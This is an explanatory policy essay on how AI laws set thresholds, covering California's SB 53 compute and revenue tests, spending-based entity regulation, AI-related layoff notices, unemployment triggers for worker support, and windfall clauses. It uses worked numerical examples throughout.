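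A frontier law doesn't have to cover every harm AI can cause, because other laws deal with many of the harms it excludes. Fraud is already a crime, and a shop that loses a week's sales may be able to sue. A regulator with 30 staff would probably do worse at preventing pandemics if it also had to investigate voice scams.

However, each condition excludes some harm that the others would include. Suppose 70% of severe AI harm comes from models above the compute threshold, 60% of that harm involves one of the listed acts, and half of the harm that meets both conditions comes from a single large incident. The definition then covers 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%, of severe AI harm, although each condition seems reasonable by itself.

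Some of SB 53's narrowness was also a concession to its opponents. The legislature dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Dropping the audits made it harder for outsiders to check whether companies keep their promises, without making the definition any more certain.

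When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he made a strong argument against relying on size, objecting that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The hypothetical virus-laboratory model took a thousandth of that computation, so it would fall below the threshold, and a law written to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic would not apply to it. It also may not be a "foundation model", since the FRONTIER Act requires those to be general in output and adaptable to many tasks.

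The single-incident rule is easier to defend than the compute limit. It keeps the law focused on disasters that leave no time to correct a mistake, and small harms that add up have other remedies. The compute limit excludes models for a reason unrelated to what they can do, and legislators could lower it without losing much certainty. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost almost $140 million. Reaching 10^25 would cost almost $14 million, so the lower limit would still affect few hobbyists or university departments.

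Legislators could also copy the EU and let officials designate a smaller model when tests show it is dangerous. The developer would get less warning, but only when someone had found a specific reason for concern.

Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California has the first opportunity to make such changes, and that its choices will affect AI policy well beyond the state. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, with its first assessment due by 1 January 2027. The department can recommend a new threshold, but the legislature would have to pass another law to adopt it.

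## What would a threshold based on economic effects look like?

California's yearly review will also cover a revenue threshold. Under SB 53, a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Economic thresholds for AI therefore already exist in law, but this one measures a company's size rather than AI's effect on the economy. Legislators and companies have also proposed thresholds based on layoffs, unemployment and extraordinary profits.

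### The size of the developer

California requires more of frontier developers with higher revenue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about a new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses. Only large developers, as defined by revenue, also have to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

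A revenue threshold mainly identifies which companies can afford to comply. If the extra duties cost $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. The maximum fine, however, doesn't rise with revenue. It is $1 million per violation, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the threshold and 0.002% for one that earns $50 billion.

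Revenue also roughly indicates how many people a company's products reach, much like the EU's count of business users. Revenue of $500 million doesn't indicate economic transformation, since it is only about 0.0005% of world output.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, adds a spending test. A developer would count as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The bill applies these tests on the first day of every month, so it would cover a fast-growing company sooner than California does. Suppose a company has already spent $1 billion when it starts selling its model in January, and it takes in $50 million a month. It would become large under the federal bill on 1 March,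 but not in California until the following January.

Spending is the more useful measure for safety because a company has to spend the money before it has a powerful model. But the bill also requires revenue. A laboratory that spent $2 billion a year, sold nothing and kept its best model to itself would not count as large under either law. The developer in Kokotajlo's example, who keeps a superhuman agent locked up, fits this description.

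The bill's rules for updating the compute threshold also cover these dollar amounts, so officials could raise them but not lower them.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law on frontier AI should use a developer's size as its main test, whatever models the developer is building. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

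Part of the case for a threshold based on research spending is that a budget is much easier to add up than training compute, which is surprisingly hard to define. Suppose a training run crashes after 3 × 10^25 operations, and the developer goes back to an earlier copy of the model and uses another 8 × 10^25 to finish. The total exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if the wasted work counts. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count the computation used to produce artificial training data. Different states could give different answers, and a developer could arrange its work to stay just under the threshold.

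Many dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A company might let a spy steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee has sabotaged its safety tests. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. American law already largely regulates banks as companies rather than product by product, because a bank's products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulation, by contrast, focuses on individual products, which change little once they are made.

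Rules about companies also avoid arguments over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models. A regulator could ask a company to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training or using, instead of asking for a report on each release.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's best argument for a spending threshold is that the obvious alternative, a law that applies only to models with dangerous abilities, would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. The public currently depends on developers to find them. A company couldn't avoid a spending threshold, by contrast, by running fewer safety tests.

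The choice of test greatly affects which companies a law covers. The first three developers in the table have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Developer | Large under SB 53 | Large under the FRONTIER Act, July version | Covered by the $1 billion spending test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A start-up that spent $100 million, $300 million and $700 million on AI in three years, with revenue of $65 million in total | No | Yes | Only if it plans to spend over $1 billion this year |
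| A secretive laboratory that spends $2 billion a year and has no revenue | No | No | Yes |
| A retailer with $100 billion in yearly revenue that has spent $300 million on AI | Yes | No | No |
| The virus-laboratory company, with $20 million in yearly revenue and a small model | No | No | No |

A company could try to avoid a spending test by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely work, because courts and regulators have long experience of treating such subsidiaries as one company, and only a handful of companies could plausibly be at the frontier. Both SB 53 and the federal bill already count affiliates together.

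The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. If models well behind the frontier can help someone make a biological weapon, a law that applies only to the biggest spenders won't cover those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer. They think that society would need to invest heavily in protecting its infrastructure, and that the largest developers would still need their own rules.

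The argument is more convincing about what the duties should be than about who should have them. A rule against careless handling of secrets should apply to the whole company. But the cost of building a dangerous model may fall, so a $1 billion threshold could go out of date like the threshold of 10^26 operations, though more slowly.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act combine the two approaches, so a developer's revenue matters only if the developer has trained a model above the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a combination like this a sensible intermediate step, but it keeps the weaknesses of the compute threshold.

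### Layoff notices

A threshold can also depend on how AI affects workers. Since 1 October, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), better known as SB 5, has required employers that notify the state of a mass layoff to disclose whether the job losses "are related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change".

The duty applies only to layoffs that already require notice under federal law. That law covers employers with 100 or more employees and generally requires them to give workers 60 days' notice, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. A company with 80 employees that replaced half of them with software would not have to disclose the layoffs.

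According to the Future of Privacy Forum, June's federal discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have required employers to give 60 days' notice when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff. The notice would have had to describe the AI, estimate its share of the job losses and list any efforts to retrain people before the layoff.

That share may be hard to estimate. Suppose an insurer cuts 200 jobs and attributes 80 of the cuts to AI software, 70 to falling sales and 50 to moving work to an office in another country. AI's share appears to be 40%. But if the foreign office can do the work only because its staff use AI, the share could be 65%. An employer might prefer the lower figure to avoid bad publicity, or the higher one to persuade investors that it is modernising rather than losing customers.

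Connecticut's question doesn't require this calculation, but it provides less information. "Related to" could cover almost any connection, and an employer can answer yes because of a new warehouse conveyor belt. The state's labour commissioner decides what the form looks like and could improve it by asking about AI separately.

Neither rule would detect a company that shrinks by not hiring. If 10% of an employer's staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, it loses more than a quarter of its workforce in three years without laying anyone off. The people most affected may be graduates it would otherwise have hired, who would not appear in any notice.

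Layoff notices are a poor basis for deciding who deserves support, but they are most useful as an early warning because they can give local officials two months to arrange help before workers' pay stops.

### Support that starts automatically

Several proposals would increase support for workers once disruption reached a preset level. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes "adaptive safety nets". The government would first make sure existing programmes worked well, then define cash payments, training and wage insurance that would expand when disruption from AI passed certain thresholds. *Wage insurance* pays part of the difference in pay when someone who has lost a job takes a lower-paid one. OpenAI's summary doesn't give the thresholds, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "early and exploratory".

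Anthropic (2026) gives figures in its economic policy framework, which uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger:

| Unemployment | Examples of the response |
| --- | --- |
| About 5%, with people changing jobs unusually fast | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, tax credits for companies that retrain staff instead of dismissing them |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules to slow the pace of displacement |
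| Above historical peaks | Income support lasting years, and possibly new taxes, a universal basic income or public funds that own shares in AI |

The last threshold needs a number, because "historical peaks" could refer to April 2020, when US unemployment reached 14.8%, or to 1933, when it was around 25%. In today's labor force, the difference is about 17 million workers. Anthropic also describes this level as one "never before sustained", which suggests that duration matters as well as the rate.

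Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the job market settles down, from an enduring fall in the demand for human work. The first calls for temporary government support, and the second for permanent changes. Tax credits for keeping staff, for example, might save jobs during a short shock, but during a lasting decline they could keep unproductive companies in business and tie people's incomes to jobs that are disappearing. Similarly, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, would consider a universal basic income if AI reduced the demand for labour more permanently, and suggested paying for it with taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains, as Fortune (2026) reported.

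Unemployment figures have a serious weakness as a trigger because they count only people who are looking for work. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) describe four scenarios for the next 30 years in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* In the worst for workers, which they call "major permanent job displacement", productivity growth rises by a percentage point a year and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Unemployment rises by only 2 points, but the share of adults working or looking for work falls by 4 points, or roughly 11 million people at today's population. If unemployment started at 4.5%, it would end at 6.5% and never reach Anthropic's 10% threshold.

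Anthropic also recommends watching signals such as wages and labour force participation, but watching a signal doesn't trigger any payments. A better trigger would be the share of people in their main working years who don't have a job, whether or not they are looking for one.

### A spike and a lasting rise

Suppose a country uses this trigger, and 20% of its people aged 25 to 54 normally have no job, including students, parents at home and people too ill to work. Extra support starts when that share is at least 2 percentage points above normal, which here means 22% or more.

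The country could face two different disruptions. In one, a failure of widely used AI software closes thousands of businesses for a quarter, the share jumps to 25%, and everyone is back at work by the next quarter. In the other, companies replace people permanently and the share rises to 23% and stays there.

| Quarter | Spike | Spike, four-quarter average | Lasting rise | Lasting rise, four-quarter average |
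| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 21.25% | 23% | 20.75% |
| 2 | 20% | 21.25% | 23% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 21.25% | 23% | **22.25%** |
| 4 | 20% | 21.25% | 23% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 23% | 23% |

A test based on a single quarter would start support immediately in both cases, and the spike would look like the worse problem. The four-quarter average never reaches 22% after the spike, but it does in the third quarter of the lasting rise. A test based on the average would therefore start support only for the lasting rise, but with a delay.

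The same calculation works for other periods. If the share rises by *r* points and stays there, an average over *n* quarters passes a threshold of *h* points after

*n* × *h* ÷ *r* quarters, rounded up.

A four-quarter average would take 4 × 2 ÷ 3, or 2.67, quarters to pass the test, which rounds up to three. An eight-quarter average would take six. A one-quarter spike can pass the four-quarter test by itself only if it is at least 8 points high, and a government would probably want to help people then anyway.

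The best averaging period depends on the policy. If the country has 130 million people in this age group, a lasting rise of 3 points puts about 4 million of them out of work, and they can't wait nine months for help with rent. A sensible law would use two tests. Unemployment benefits could expand after one bad quarter, since the government can easily reverse the expansion. A new tax or a permanent basic income could require a two-year average.

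Legislators also need to decide what "normal" means. A fixed baseline prevents a lasting rise from being counted as normal. If legislators instead compared the latest four quarters with the three years before them, the rise would gradually become part of the baseline. In the example, the normal share would reach 21.25% by the ninth quarter, the gap would fall to 1.75 points, and the extra support would stop, although nobody had found a job.

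This trigger doesn't require proof that AI caused the job losses, so a deep recession unrelated to AI could set it off. That is an advantage for worker support. A clerk who loses a job to a recession needs money as much as one who loses it to software, and requiring proof would force officials to investigate millions of dismissals. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticises OpenAI's proposal because it includes help aimed at "industry-specific displacement". Trade Adjustment Assistance, a now-defunct American programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, had similarly restrictive eligibility rules.

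Knowing whether AI caused the unemployment matters more for stronger measures. At about 10% unemployment, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives to slow the displacement of workers, applied to every company so that none gains by ignoring them. If a banking crisis had caused the unemployment, slowing AI adoption might do little for workers and could delay the recovery.

### When one company earns a fortune

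A third kind of economic threshold is based on a company's extreme profits. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they became enormous. The clause measures profit as a share of gross world product, so the threshold rises with inflation and economic growth.

Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company promises to pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profits above that. If the company makes $50 billion in profit, it owes nothing. If AI brings it $2 trillion in profit in a year, it owes 1% of $900 billion plus 20% of $1 trillion, or $209 billion.

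Companies are most likely to agree to the clause before anyone knows which of them will have to pay. For a company that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $2 trillion next year, the clause has an expected cost of about $209 million. Once the company has earned those profits, it would save $209 billion by getting out of the clause, so the clause has to be a binding contract.

The weakness of a windfall clause is that large gains may be spread across many companies. Ten companies that each earned $90 billion would owe nothing, despite earning $900 billion together. If competition passed most of the gains on to customers, there might be little profit to share and less need to share it. But if employers used cheap AI to replace their staff, the gains could go to thousands of ordinary companies that had never signed a windfall clause, though a tax on profits or capital gains would reach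 them.

Profit has also been used to define AGI. The $100 billion figure that METR lists comes from a 2024 press report about an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which reportedly defined AGI as AI systems that could generate that much profit in total. The definition mattered because reaching AGI would limit Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

A threshold of $100 billion in total profit is a poor test of intelligence, because how soon a model reaches it depends on price as well as capability. Suppose 500 million people pay $20 a month for a model that costs $40 billion a year to run. The profit is $80 billion a year, and the total passes $100 billion in the second year. If a competitor forces the price down to $10, the same model makes $20 billion a year and takes five years to reach the threshold.

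A profit threshold is easier to understand as a contract term, because investors care when they will get their money back and auditors can measure profit more easily than intelligence. But a test of what systems *could* earn still leaves room for argument, since someone has to predict future sales. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a revised agreement in which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. This made the decision less dependent on OpenAI's judgement, but the panel would still need a definition of AGI.

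### Is it too late by then?

The main objection to economic thresholds is that they are met only after AI has affected the economy. This objection is decisive if the goal is to prevent disasters, because the harm may come before the economic effect or never show up in economic figures. Tests of a developer's revenue and spending avoid this problem, but only because they can be met before AI has an economic effect.

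The objection has little force when the purpose is to share gains. Nobody can distribute $209 billion before a company has earned it, and a payment that arrives a year late is still worth nearly as much. The agreement, however, has to be made early. Anthropic similarly proposes starting its investment accounts while unemployment is still low, because money invested earlier has longer to grow. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $5,000 becomes about $6,400 in five years and $13,300 in 20.

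Legislators may also find it easier to agree in advance on a law that takes effect only if the threshold is met. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) says that many of OpenAI's proposals would become politically viable only after severe disruption, but opponents would concede less by voting for a conditional law. Suppose the extra support would cost $200 billion a year if the threshold were met. A legislator who thinks this has a 2% chance of happening would expect an average cost of $4 billion a year. A colleague who puts the chance at 50% would expect $100 billion, but would also think that millions of people would need the support. Both can vote for the law without settling their disagreement about AI.

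Support for workers falls between these cases. Back pay can replace lost wages, but it can't return a home the family has already had to sell. The remedy is to start the first payments quickly and accept some false alarms. Since 1970, a US programme has extended unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the programme's triggers can act late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and the same in every state.

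Even a well-designed trigger needs a working payment system. During the pandemic, many states took months to deliver emergency extensions because their old computer systems couldn't process so many claims. If that happened again after the nine-month wait in the example, a laid-off clerk could go a year without the extra money.
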